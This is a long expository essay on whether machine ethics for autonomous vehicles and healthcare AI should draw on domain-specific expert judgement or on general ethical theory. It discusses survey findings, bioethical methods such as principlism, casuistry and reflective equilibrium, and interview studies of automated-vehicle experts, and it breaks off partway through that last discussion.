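# Domain-specific moral judgement in autonomous vehicles and healthcare AI, and its combination with general ethical theory

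## Why machine ethics turned to particular domains

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines, including robots, cars and software, whose decisions take moral considerations into account. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy. One source of moral content for these machines is general ethical theory, an account of right and wrong meant to hold in every area of life. Another is domain ethics, which consists of the norms, codes and settled case judgements that people recognise within one practice, such as medicine or road traffic. Since 2020, several reviewers of the field have urged builders to pay more attention to domains, and researchers have tried this in areas including driving and healthcare.

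General theories fall into three large families. Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes, and its best-known version, utilitarianism, asks for the greatest overall well-being. Deontology holds that some duties and prohibitions bind us even when breaking them would have better outcomes. Virtue ethics centres moral evaluation on the character and motives of the person acting. (A smaller group of philosophers, the particularists, doubt that any universal principle works and treat moral rules as rules of thumb.)

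Suppose an ambulance carrying a critically ill patient reaches a red light. A consequentialist compares the minutes saved with the risk to crossing traffic. A deontologist has to rank the duty to obey the signal against the duty to rescue, while a virtue ethicist asks what a conscientious ambulance driver would do. All of them can probably conclude, with some work, that the ambulance may go through, but people who know road traffic already know this. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe a model of automated driving based on the same idea, in which a vehicle's role determines how strictly a rule binds it.

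Similar conflicts arise in healthcare. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, respecting their choice conflicts with trying to keep them alive. According to Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, the ethically accepted course is to try to change the patient's mind, because the patient may not have foreseen the consequences of refusing, which makes the refusal less than fully autonomous. This reason would not apply to a patient who fully understood the consequences and still refused. General theories leave many of these details open. Medical ethicists have had to settle them, and they share a vocabulary for doing so in the four principles of respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

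A domain expert is someone with recognised training or experience in the practice concerned. An experienced nurse may be a domain expert without having read any ethical theory, and being a moral philosopher is not enough to qualify.

### The 2020 survey

The best figures on how builders have used these two sources come from Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics" and "robot ethics". The searches returned 706 results, presumably with repeats, and 37 of those met the selection criteria. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new. They ended up with 49 papers describing 48 systems.

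The team included only papers that reported building a system, or described one in enough detail for someone else to build it, and whose main focus was ethical behaviour. It left out purely theoretical work and studies that collected people's moral judgements without putting them into a system. So the figures don't measure how much has been written on the ethics of medicine or driving. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory behind each system. The team then sent a draft to 45 of the original authors. Eighteen replied, twelve of them with corrections (mostly minor) or extra citations, and the team changed six entries across four papers.

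Almost three in four of the systems surveyed were not domain-specific. Of the dozen or so that were, about six are medical and only two concern cars, going by the survey's table. The rest are in military, engineering and home-care settings. The sample therefore provides only two systems from which to generalise about moral judgement in vehicles.

About half the systems used a single type of theory. The survey lists fifteen as deontological, nine as consequentialist and none as pure virtue ethics. It attributes the absence of pure virtue ethics to the difficulty of turning character traits into instructions. Around a quarter of the systems combined two or more types of theory. Most of the others either let the user choose a theory or were hard to classify.

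The figures on evaluation are the worst. Over half of the systems had no evaluation or only an informal one, which might mean a few worked examples or a remark that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so somebody still has to show that the specification is morally right.

Testing a system's moral judgement requires a standard to compare it with, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find fault with all the usual ones. Public opinion once accepted slavery, experts in normative ethics disagree, sometimes deeply, and the law does not cover most of everyday morality. Within a particular domain, practitioners may agree on the right answer to a typical case even where philosophers do not agree on a theory. The survey's table slightly supports this, since most of the handful of systems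 that researchers tested against expert judgement belong to engineering, the military or medicine.

### The recommendation and its reasons

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that ethical theory "needs to be combined with domain-specific ethics as accepted by domain experts". Their reasons are that human morality is too complex for any one classical theory to capture, that even experts can rationally disagree about a dilemma, and that users may reject a machine built on one theory alone, which would make it useless.

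These reasons do not clearly support the conclusion. If one theory misses part of morality, the natural remedy is to add a second theory, and the survey does call for more systems that combine theories. Disagreement among experts is equally a problem for domain ethics, since doctors and nurses can disagree with each other too. Expert approval also might not lead users to accept a system, because users are often not experts. Passengers in an automated car have no special training in road safety, and they might think a decision is wrong even if a panel of traffic specialists approves it.

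The same survey gives a better argument for focusing on particular domains. Appropriate action can depend on the domain, and restricting a system to one domain makes the job more manageable. The survey also claims that in many domains hard dilemmas are unlikely to arise, and that experts and the public largely agree on what conduct is adequate. If that is right, developers could make considerable progress without settling any dispute in moral philosophy. But the survey gives no citation for this empirical claim, which must be truer of some domains than of others.

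The survey recommends that builders start from ethical theory combined with the ethics of the domain, and only then discuss whether users accept the result and where it departs from social norms. It also calls for benchmarks for each domain, which would be sets of typical cases with answers on which the domain's experts agree. It describes collecting these cases as just as important as creating the machines.

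Nallur reached a similar position in the same year through a qualitative survey of selected work, which gives no count of domain-specific systems to compare with the other survey's. He criticizes researchers for concentrating on very few domains while still treating ethics as general, as if an ethical machine were one that applies broad philosophical ideas in any setting. He argues that the ethics we expect of an autonomous vehicle differs from what we expect of a healthcare robot. He therefore suggests domain-specific ethics as an intermediate step towards machines that behave ethically, though he says this is speculation.

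What he means by it is less clear than it first looks, because Nallur also says in his conclusion that the same machine should handle different contexts by updating its credence in each theory, that is, its degree of confidence in consequentialism, deontology and so on. On that view, the domain only determines how far the machine should trust each general theory, and contributes no norms of its own. This is a weaker idea than the one Tolmeijer and colleagues defend, and Nallur's own antibiotic example suggests that it is too weak. It is hard to see how shifting confidence from one theory to another would produce the point that an uninformed refusal is not fully autonomous.

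Nallur is more persuasive on testing. He compares ten implementations and records user studies for only three. Two of these involve care robots, one for eldercare and one that steps in when relations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers go wrong. Elsewhere, researchers mostly rely on a few dilemmas, such as the runaway trolley that will kill either five people or one. Only one of the four dilemmas he lists comes from a recognisable practice, and it concerns whether a healthcare robot may lie to get a patient to live more healthily.

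### Whether domain work has grown

The evidence that the two surveys of 2020 mark the start of a trend towards domain work is poor. Tolmeijer and colleagues give a proportion for their whole sample and do not break it down by year, so their figure cannot show whether domain work was already rising. A proper comparison would require someone to make the same yes-or-no judgement about the papers published since. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) presents an updated survey of implementations and is the natural place to look for such a figure, but the existence of an update is not evidence that domain work has risen or fallen.

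Zhong and colleagues state that most current approaches are not domain-specific, as the 2020 survey also found, but they give neither a percentage nor a breakdown over time. They describe their selection as representative, not exhaustive, so a tally of it would not give a reliable rate. They observe that medicine has attracted more work than most other domains, and they suspect that its established principles are a large part of the reason.

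One table in the survey by Zhong and colleagues lists the papers that take their rules from a particular domain, including biomedical principles, the laws of war, the rules of the air and traffic law. Leaving aside general social norms, there are seven such papers. Only one of them, by Collenette, Dennis and Fisher on the UK's Highway Code, appeared after 2020, which hardly suggests a surge. The survey also describes newer domain work elsewhere, such as a 2024 eldercare robot by Ramanayake and Nallur that uses expert knowledge to decide when to bend a rule. Domain research has continued, but these lists don't show whether it makes up a larger share of the field than it did in 2020.

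Evaluation has also remained weak. Of the papers Zhong and colleagues examined in which designers start from explicit principles or rules, nearly half have no evaluation of any kind. This is not directly comparable with the 2020 figure, which covered all types of system and also counted informal evaluations.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a narrower review with similar findings, covers systems that learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The reviewers narrowed 605 search results to 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their account of the method. They don't count domain-specific systems either, but they describe the settings in which systems were tested, many of which are toy environments. Several are grids with forbidden squares, and two papers use a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the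 ghosts is wrong. The reviewers class only two examples as sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. One of the many other examples concerns a patient's consent to treatment.

The same review lists thirteen papers under "human expert values", about as many as under deontology or consequentialism. That number mostly reflects a broad use of the word "expert" rather than the involvement of domain experts. The category covers systems that learn from anyone's demonstrations or ratings. Some of these learn preferences that are not domain ethics in any useful sense, such as a robot chef that learns what its owner likes to eat and a Tetris player that learns where people prefer the colours to go.

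Meanwhile, work on general theory has continued. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) collects 21 normative principles from philosophy that builders can put into AI systems, and describes how they have done so. Zhong and colleagues also report a rise in data sets for testing the moral judgement of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text). Many of these data sets record the opinions of the general public or follow the classical theories, so this growing area is fairly general in outlook. The turn to particular domains is better documented as advice to the field than as a change in its work.

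### The case against the turn

There are also reasons to doubt the advice. Tolmeijer and colleagues concede that a process that works in one domain may not transfer to another. Knowing when a nurse should try again to persuade a patient doesn't help a car's designers decide when it should brake. If little carries over, researchers have to repeat the work for each practice, which is expensive. Zhong and colleagues, who favour domain research, want principles and data sets for each domain in society, and ethicists, domain experts and computer scientists would have to work together on each of these.

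Another difficulty is that guidelines are less established in cars, aviation and engineering than in medicine. Zhong and colleagues note that researchers in these domains sometimes design their own rules. One aviation system ranks rules about avoiding damage and collisions, and puts them ahead of the legal rules of the air. That ranking may be sensible, but if the research team wrote it, it lacks the authority to be called the ethics of aviation, at least until pilots and others in the field have endorsed it.

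Domains also overlap. Nallur mentions emergency vehicles that might select both the best hospital for a patient and the best route to it. The first choice belongs to medicine and the second to road traffic, and the two can conflict, as when the best hospital lies at the end of the more dangerous route. Medical norms offer much guidance about the patient, and road norms about other drivers, but neither set settles how much extra danger to strangers a faster arrival justifies. A designer needs some way to compare the two kinds of risk, and people developed general ethical theories for this sort of question. The example counts against relying on domain ethics alone, but not against combining it with theory.

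The last objection concerns timing. Tolmeijer and colleagues based part of their case on the state of technology in 2020. Successful AI was narrow, with each system doing one specific task, and artificial general intelligence did not exist, so ethics for one domain at a time seemed suitable. They made this argument before general-purpose language models came into wide use. Their premise still fits a program that only steers a car, but it fits poorly with a model that can answer a nurse's question about a refused antibiotic and then a motorist's question about a red light. A nurse who consults such a model is still bound by the norms of the ward, but the model's builders can no longer settle in advance which domain's norms it will need.

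## How philosophers connect general theory with the ethics of a practice

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what general moral theory can contribute to medicine, and much of their thinking about how to connect theory with a practice comes from that argument. They disagree about which to revise when a theory conflicts with a settled judgement about a case. They also disagree about whether domain experts, such as doctors, apply principles that come from elsewhere, provide evidence about which principles are right, or create their practice's own norms.

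One case is useful for comparing the accounts. A woman in her seventies has pneumonia, and an antibiotic would very probably save her life. She is competent, meaning she can understand her situation, weigh her options and reach a decision. She knows she will probably die without the drug, but she refuses it because she has lived with a serious lung disease for years and doesn't want any more time in hospital. Most medical ethicists would say her doctor must not force the drug on her. The accounts mostly support this verdict, but for different reasons.

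### Deducing the answer from one theory

The most direct method is to choose a general theory, add the facts and deduce what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, many of the philosophers who entered bioethics in the early 1970s hoped to work roughly like this. Joseph Fletcher, for example, took a utilitarian approach to a wide range of medical questions, and Alan Donagan took a Kantian approach to informed consent. A theory seemed to offer guidance where ordinary moral habits gave none, and a way to settle conflicts between ordinary duties.

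An act utilitarian, who judges each act by its own consequences, would weigh the extra time the drug would give the woman against the distress of forced treatment and the risk that other patients who heard about it might avoid hospitals. Accepting her refusal would probably have better consequences overall. But if she were thirty, would recover fully and would be grateful a year later, the same theory could require the doctor to force the drug on her. A rule utilitarian instead asks which general rule would have the best consequences, and a rule of accepting competent refusals does well on that test. A Kantian would say that forcing the drug on her fails to respect her as a rational agent. Kant also thought that people have a duty to preserve their own lives, so a Kantian might think she is wrong to refuse and still deny that anyone may override her decision.

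Even people who share a theory can disagree about the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as one reason why the period of deduction was short, along with the difficulty of defending one theory against its rivals. It also questions why the public should be subject to an ethicist's personal preference for Kant. Theories are also often too coarse. Norman Daniels, who applied John Rawls's theory of justice to health care, came to admit that philosophical theory was not fine-grained enough for actual policy. Similarly, Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, thinks that people need to supplement norms such as treating people fairly with, for example, paradigm cases, empirical data and the experience of organisations. He therefore doubts that applied ethics is just the application of general theories.

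Perhaps the best-known evidence against deduction comes from Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked with the US commission on the protection of human research subjects in the 1970s. He reported that its members agreed fairly easily even on difficult cases, although they held very different moral theories. If they had been deducing their answers from those theories, they should have disagreed about the cases too. This is suggestive, but it doesn't refute deduction, because different theories can imply the same verdict, as they mostly do for the woman with pneumonia.

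Defenders of a single theory can also accept that people don't consult it for every decision. R. M. Hare's version of consequentialism has two levels. At the critical level people work out which principles would have the best results, and at the intuitive level they follow those principles without calculating. Campbell (2021), in *Moral Thinking and Common Morality*, argues that the four principles of medical ethics meet Hare's criteria for the intuitive level. A doctor could then accept the woman's refusal out of respect for autonomy, while consequentialism explains why doctors should have that principle. This view is more plausible than simple deduction, but the doctor must return to the critical level whenever two principles conflict, and refusals of life-saving treatment are a standard example of such a conflict.

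In all of these versions, the domain expert supplies facts, such as the chance that the antibiotic will work, and acts on the answer. The expert's moral opinions have no special authority.

### The four principles and the common morality

In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which made the four principles famous. Beauchamp describes himself as a rule utilitarian and Childress is a Christian deontologist, so they had to agree on principles without agreeing on a theory to justify them. The first edition nevertheless included a diagram suggesting that theory justifies principles, principles justify rules, and rules justify judgements about cases. They later abandoned this top-down model.

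Since the third edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress have grounded their principles in what they call the common morality, the norms that all morally serious people share. Examples include telling the truth and keeping promises. In their view, these norms apply to everyone and have authority because they have helped people flourish in many times and places.

Each principle is prima facie, a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* explains that a prima facie duty always binds unless it conflicts with a stronger one, and that a person finds their actual duty by weighing all the competing duties. For the woman's doctor, respect for autonomy is a reason to accept her refusal, and beneficence is a reason to give her the drug. Non-maleficence gives reasons on both sides, because forced treatment would hurt and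 frighten her, but she could die without treatment. Justice makes little difference unless the drug is scarce. Since the woman is competent and well informed, and the decision mainly affects her own life, autonomy outweighs beneficence.

The principles don't come with weights. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser, who developed a rival account of common morality, complain that without a ranking too much depends on intuition. The bioethicist John McMillan adds that newcomers tend to sort every problem under one of the principles and then give autonomy priority. That habit would produce the accepted answer about the woman with pneumonia, so reaching that answer is weak evidence that someone has weighed the principles.

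Beauchamp and Childress reply that they are offering a practical framework, not a theory, and that no ranking of the principles would hold up over time. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, Beauchamp also argues that nobody facing a conflict of principles can avoid using judgement, in law or elsewhere. He holds that such judgements aren't arbitrary if they stay within the demands of the principles. But this condition excludes little. Forcing the drug on the woman would serve beneficence and withholding it would respect her autonomy, so a doctor could claim to be acting on a principle either way. Beauchamp does say that using principles skilfully depends on character and moral insight, which is probably true of good doctors but also means that some of the answer comes from the doctor.

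*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) raises a related objection to principlism, the usual name for the four-principle approach. It argues that nobody can weigh principles without a view about which things are good and bad for people, and that principlism has no theory of this. The doctor can't compare a few more years of life with the harm of forced treatment without some idea of how good those years would be. One possible answer is that respect for autonomy leaves this question to the woman herself. That seems right for her, but it doesn't help with patients who can't express a view.

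On this account, domain experts still mainly apply principles. Their experience has more influence than it does under deduction, because someone has to balance the principles.

### Specification

Henry Richardson proposed an alternative to balancing in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). Specifying a norm means making it more precise for a kind of case by adding who must act, when, how and for what purpose. The narrower norm must remain a version of the original, so that anyone who follows it also satisfies the original.

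For example, "respect patients' autonomy" might become "do not treat a competent, informed adult who refuses treatment". "Do good for patients" might become "give patients the treatment most likely to help them, if they accept it or cannot decide". After both changes, the norms no longer conflict over the woman with pneumonia. The doctor doesn't need to show that her autonomy outweighs her life, because the specified duty to do good does not include forcing treatment on her.

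One objection is that someone else could specify the norms differently. A paternalist might write "respect patients' choices, unless they will lead to a preventable death", which also removes the conflict but reverses the verdict. Richardson answers that a good specification has to fit with the other norms we accept on reflection. The paternalist's version fits badly with letting people refuse risky operations or climb dangerous mountains. This test is reasonable, but it means that much depends on how we judge fit. Beauchamp and Childress adopted specification, but they warn that it can be arbitrary and doesn't always remove the need for balancing.

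A more general objection is that no set of rules, however detailed, can capture everything that matters morally. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability thesis. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) defends the thesis and treats it as a challenge to fully specified principlism. Suppose the woman refuses because her son, who will inherit her house, has convinced her that she is a burden. The norm about informed refusals then needs another clause about pressure from relatives, and someone has to decide how much pressure is too much. A defender of specification can reply that a hospital only needs norms for the cases it is likely to meet. This is a good defence of specified norms as guidance, but it concedes that they cannot replace judgement.

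Specification gives domain experts a larger role. An experienced nurse has probably seen cases like the son's, which a philosopher might never think of. Experts can say which clauses a norm needs, even if the norm's authority still comes from a general principle.

### Reasoning from cases

Casuistry is the method of settling a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. Albert Jonsen and Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), which was partly inspired by Toulmin's experience with the commission. On the more radical version, people are most confident about particular cases, and principles only summarise the judgements they have already made. On the moderate version, principles have some force of their own, and the casuist uses them to decide which features of a case matter.

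A casuist would judge the case of the woman with pneumonia by comparing it with cases that have widely accepted answers. Rhodes (2019), in *Why not common morality?*, mentions patients who refuse surgery for a ruptured appendix because they fear an invasion by aliens. Doctors may oppose that refusal. But when a competent adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, most medical ethicists think that doctors must accept the refusal. The woman understands her illness and has stable reasons that make sense given her life, so her case is closer to that of the Jehovah's Witness. The casuist reaches the usual verdict without deciding what autonomy is or how much weight it has.

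The casuist still has to explain how to tell which similarities matter. All of these patients refuse something that could save their lives. The comparison works only if the patient's state of mind matters more than the size of the risk, and that looks like a principle. A moderate casuist can agree, but moderate casuistry then becomes hard to distinguish from applying principles to cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A radical casuist might say instead that experienced people just see the resemblance. If so, two experienced doctors who see different resemblances have no obvious way to settle their disagreement.

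Casuistry can also be too conservative. If doctors had always overruled refusals like the woman's, a casuist relying on those past cases would overrule hers too. Critics add that the medical profession's own interests can influence which situations people notice as moral cases. These are serious problems for a method that treats experts' verdicts as its main evidence. The moderate version can partly answer them because it lets people use principles to criticise a line of past decisions.

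### Reflective equilibrium and particularism

Reflective equilibrium is a method in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit each other. Rawls formulated it in 1971. In the narrow form, people adjust only their principles and judgements. In the wide form, which Daniels helped to develop, they also bring in background moral and social theories.

Suppose a doctor begins with the principle "always save a life when you can" but also feels sure that it would be wrong to force the antibiotic on the woman. These conflict, and the doctor is more confident about the woman, so the doctor changes the principle to "save a life when you can, unless the patient refuses". This gives the wrong result for the patient who fears aliens, so the doctor adds that a patient who refuses must be competent. A wider theory of persons or freedom may help explain why competence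 should matter. The doctor ends up with roughly the norm that Richardson's method produced, but the woman's case was part of the evidence for the norm and not merely a consequence of it.

A standard objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. Someone who thinks that doctors always know best could revise their other beliefs to match. Wide equilibrium is supposed to make this harder by requiring the person to consider theories and facts that count against the prejudice, but it doesn't make it impossible. Beauchamp and Childress, who now use the wide form, try to add a safeguard by treating the common morality as a foundation that is not open to revision. John Arras, another bioethicist, doubted that this helps. He saw no good reason to exempt those norms when all our other considered judgements are open to change. He also asked what remains distinctive about a principle-based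 approach if its principles have no priority over cases or theories.

Under reflective equilibrium, experts' judgements are evidence, but other people can reject them. Some philosophers have since proposed a collective version that draws on the judgements of many people.

Particularists go further in rejecting principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. The fact that a drug would prolong life is usually a reason to give it, but it might be a reason against if the extra weeks would contain only suffering. A particularist doctor would consider everything about the woman, including her illness, her understanding and her reasons for refusing, and would probably conclude that her refusal is decisive in this case, without inferring a general rule about refusals.

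The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out an argument against the view that moral judgement can do without principles. Good judges work out what is right from the non-moral features of a situation. According to the argument, they could not do this without at least implicit knowledge of regularities connecting those features with right and wrong, and moral principles state such regularities. Particularists can reply that people often have reliable skills without knowing rules that would generate the same answers. Most of us, for instance, can recognise a friend's face without being able to state a rule for doing so.

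That reply may rescue particularism as an account of individual judgement, but particularism is much less attractive as a basis for medicine. Rhodes objects to the four principles because patients need to know what they can reasonably expect from their doctors. The objection applies with more force to particularism, since a patient can't check in advance what a particularist doctor will decide. Particularism also gives great authority to the expert's judgement, which the expert may be unable to explain to anyone else.

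### A separate ethics for medicine

Rosamond Rhodes rejects the assumption that medical ethics comes from the morality of everyday life, and offers seven counterexamples. A nurse in a crowded emergency room may not sit with a newspaper and a coffee, though other people may. Doctors have to base their recommendations on evidence, while anyone may choose a holiday by gut feeling. Ordinary people may gossip, avoid those they disapprove of and sleep with any consenting adult, but doctors must keep patients' information confidential, treat patients without judging their worth and not have sex with a patient, even one who consents. Doctors also have to ask questions that would be rude at a dinner party. They have to check whether patients know what they are doing, which politeness requires us to presume of other adults.

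Rhodes explains these differences by what society allows the profession to do. Doctors may cut people open, give them poisons and sometimes treat them against their will. Such powers are dangerous, so people can safely grant them only to a group they trust. Rhodes derives two basic duties from this: to deserve trust and to use medical knowledge and powers for the benefit of patients and society. She lists sixteen duties in total, including respecting autonomy and assessing whether patients are able to decide. She thinks that medical professionals must define these duties themselves, because only they understand the work well enough.

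In the case of the woman with pneumonia, this approach first requires her doctor to assess whether she is competent, which a friend at her bedside would have no duty to do. Having found that she is, the doctor must respect her decision, because both duties belong to the profession and patients could not trust doctors who ignored them.

The counterexamples are less damaging to common morality than Rhodes suggests. She admits that either doctors have different principles or their situation differs in a morally significant way. If only the situation differs, common morality can survive. A babysitter who reads the newspaper while a child climbs out of a window also does wrong, because she has agreed to look after the child. Rhodes replies that a promise can't turn a moral responsibility into its opposite. But promises often make permissible things wrong, and consent can make intrusive questions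 acceptable, such as an accountant's questions about a client's finances. Checking a patient's competence is harder to explain this way, but ordinary morality does let a passer-by pull a delirious man out of traffic without his permission.

*Doctors should be morally common*, a reply to Rhodes, claims that all seven of her examples illustrate the opposite of what she intends. It also argues that a distinctively medical ethics would be dangerous because it would separate doctors' decisions from the patients they serve. In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) say that Rhodes has misunderstood them, and in particular that they do not treat the ethics of a profession as a mere extrapolation from common morality.

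The danger is real if the profession has the final say. Rhodes herself reports stark disagreements between existing codes of medical ethics, and takes them as a sign that medicine needs a theory. Her appeal to trust also gives outsiders a way to object, because a professional norm that gives patients good reason to distrust doctors fails by her own standard, whatever doctors think of it. So her account is most convincing if doctors write the norms and the public can reject them.

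Annoni (2026) suggests a compromise between the two sides. He agrees with Gert and colleagues that the four principles lack a theoretical foundation, but he denies that common morality alone can produce a satisfactory medical ethics. He would start from the systematic framework of common morality and add duties specific to professional roles, which the four principles may help to express. This is close to what Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend for machine ethics, and it also explains why a doctor and a babysitter can share a morality but have different duties.

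### When the reasons come apart

The reasons behind the agreement about the woman with pneumonia lead to different answers in similar cases, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Suppose a competent patient on a ventilator asks the doctor to switch it off. Rhodes reports that Gert, Culver and Clouser count not treating someone as killing only when there is a duty to treat. In their view, a competent, rational refusal removes that duty, so the doctor who complies is not killing the patient.

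Rhodes finds this evasive. A stranger who disconnected the same patient would face a murder charge, and she can't see how the same act could be both killing and not killing. In her view, the doctor does kill the patient, but may do so because society has given doctors special permissions. A defender of Gert could answer that the acts differ because the doctor is stopping treatment he or she provides, while the stranger is interfering with someone else's. This is plausible for ventilators, but it depends on a distinction between stopping and interfering that itself needs defending.

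Now suppose the patient asks for a lethal injection. The doctor would no longer be abiding by a refusal, so Gert's reasoning about refusals doesn't justify giving the injection. Rhodes's reasoning might, since she says a doctor may be justified in performing euthanasia when others are not. Two ethicists could therefore agree about every refusal but disagree about the injection. Toulmin's commissioners may have been in the same position without discovering it. Anyone who collects experts' verdicts without their reasons should be careful about extending the verdicts to new kinds of cases.

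### Why road traffic is different

Road traffic has laws, driving tests and official guides such as Britain's Highway Code. The law also sets more general standards. British courts, for example, judge careless driving against what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. But drivers have no long-established professional ethics comparable to medicine's. They take no oath, and no professional body writes a code for ordinary motorists or disciplines those who break it. Legislators write the rules of the road, and the police and courts enforce them.

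Rhodes's distinction between roles and professions helps to explain this. She says that any adult may take on the duties of a parent or bake cakes, whereas only medical professionals may perform surgery. Driving falls somewhere between these. It is dangerous and requires a licence, but most adults can get one, and it doesn't include anything like the power to treat people against their will. Bus and ambulance drivers have further training and duties, but they are a small part of the traffic. So even if Rhodes is right about medicine, there is no similar group on the road whose authority over its own norms we could recognise.

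The experts are also harder to identify. Driving instructors know how to drive well, engineers know which junctions are dangerous, and traffic lawyers know what the rules permit, but this knowledge doesn't obviously qualify them to decide how much risk a driver may impose on a cyclist to save a passenger two minutes. The habits of experienced drivers aren't a safe guide either, since many of them regularly break the speed limit.

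Doctors and drivers also have different moral relationships with the people they affect. A doctor's patient can usually ask questions and refuse, whereas a driver affects strangers who have never agreed to anything with that driver. The driver also often has only a second or two to respond. Most of a driver's duties are duties not to endanger or obstruct people, which are already part of ordinary morality. The law has made many of them more precise, much as Richardson recommends, by turning "don't endanger others" into speed limits and rules about who goes first. Court decisions give a casuist some settled cases, but they mostly concern collisions and offences rather than the many small choices that end safely. Particularism is especially unsuitable for driving, because road users need to predict what strangers will do.

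Specification and reflective equilibrium are therefore easier to apply to road traffic than Rhodes's account is. Traffic experts can help make norms precise and offer considered judgements about cases. But where the law leaves a choice open, they can't settle it by appealing to the ethics of their profession, as a doctor sometimes can.

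## Collecting moral judgements from domain experts

Developers who want to build expert judgement into a machine must decide whose judgements count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their answers into something the machine can use (aggregation).

Suppose a team wants to know how a car should deal with a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. For standing, the team has to choose between driving instructors, traffic engineers, cyclists and others. For measurement, it could ask these people to state a rule, show them videos or record how they drive. The results may differ even for one person, since many drivers who recommend waiting don't wait. Suppose also that half of the experts would stay behind the cyclist, and the other half would cross the line to pass with two metres of space. If the team aggregates by averaging their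 road positions, the car will pass with very little room, which all of the experts think is dangerous. A majority vote would avoid this, but because the panel is evenly split, one expert's change of mind would decide how every car behaves.

### Interviews, viewpoint surveys and workshops

An interviewer puts open questions or cases to one expert at a time and can ask why. The researchers then sort the transcripts into themes. Interviews can reveal reasons the researchers had not thought of, but they are a bad way to measure how many experts hold each one. If ten experts out of forty bring up the rules of the road, the other thirty may also consider them important but not have mentioned them.

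Some surveys sort people by viewpoint. In Q-methodology, a common form, participants rank a fixed set of statements, and a statistical analysis groups people with similar rankings to produce a handful of typical viewpoints. This shows disagreement that an average would hide. But participants can't express a view that the statements leave out, and the samples are usually too small to show how common each viewpoint is. Someone also has to choose between the viewpoints before a machine can act on them.

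At a workshop, experts discuss cases and try to agree on a list of principles or verdicts. They can correct each other's factual errors and combine their judgements through discussion. Toulmin's commission was a long and formal version of this. But a list of verdicts alone leaves out the participants' differing reasons and doesn't show who deferred to a more senior colleague.

### What vehicle experts told interviewers

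Stephen Milford and his colleagues at the University of Basel have published three interview studies of people who develop or regulate automated vehicles. The 24 Swiss experts in the first study appear to be among the 46 in the other two, so the studies should not count as three independent samples.

Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024), in *Bearing the weight*, asked the Swiss group about the ethical problems of automated vehicles, who is responsible for them and where the experts' own moral views came from. Twelve accepted some moral responsibility for how the cars would behave, and five denied it. Eleven traced their sense of right and wrong to their upbringing, often mentioning parents or religion. Only one had thought systematically about its basis.

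The researchers also asked whether the experts' own moral frameworks would be a suitable guide for programming cars in collisions. Two said yes, four were unsure and eight said no. One programmer would refuse to program a car for such a dilemma without clear guidelines. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use these experts as a source of moral judgements, since many of them deny that they have the standing. Seventeen wanted an ethical framework from outside, and eight said ethicists or philosophers should help to write it. In effect, they were asking for the general ethical theory that Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend combining with domain-specific judgements.

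The experts Milford's team recruited may be right to be modest. They came from vehicle development, traffic planning, robotics and automation, and most of them know what a car's software can do, which is different from knowing about road users' moral obligations. A crash investigator or a cycling instructor would probably know more about what road users owe each other.

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) put two collision cases to the full group of 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on automated vehicles. In the first case, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers didn't describe the pedestrians, and asked what each expert would want to know about them before programming the car. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.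 The interviewers then changed the details in response to each answer, for example by adding passengers or placing a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

Thirteen experts kept their opinions on both cases. Eight changed their minds on both, another eight on only one, and eleven wavered without settling on a new answer.

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, making apparently utilitarian reasoning the most common kind. But some of them had practical reasons for steering towards one person rather than a group, such as that one person's movements are easier to predict. Another thought that sacrificing one person could be right only if it saved a great many. The seventeen also seem to include an expert who pointed out that doctors may not kill a healthy person for organs that would save ten others. This argument against counting lives comes from medicine, where the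 case is much more settled than similar cases on the road.

Ten experts put great weight on obeying the rules. One of them would keep the car off the pavement even if several passengers died as a result. Another argued that once programmers allow a car to leave its lane in some circumstances, they need a list of exceptions that nobody could complete. The study's conclusions mention vulnerable road users in this context, but mainly as people who must obey the rules too. Several experts held that a pedestrian in the wrong place bears some responsibility for a crash. (One disagreed strongly, and called the very idea of jaywalking unethical because it takes public space away from people.)

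Concern for pedestrians appeared more clearly in the boulder case. Eight experts would not change their answers, reasoning that the car's occupant had chosen the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. This distinction is reasonable for adults. One expert also applied it to children in the car because their parents had accepted the risk, but this is less convincing because a small child has no more say in the journey than the pedestrian does.

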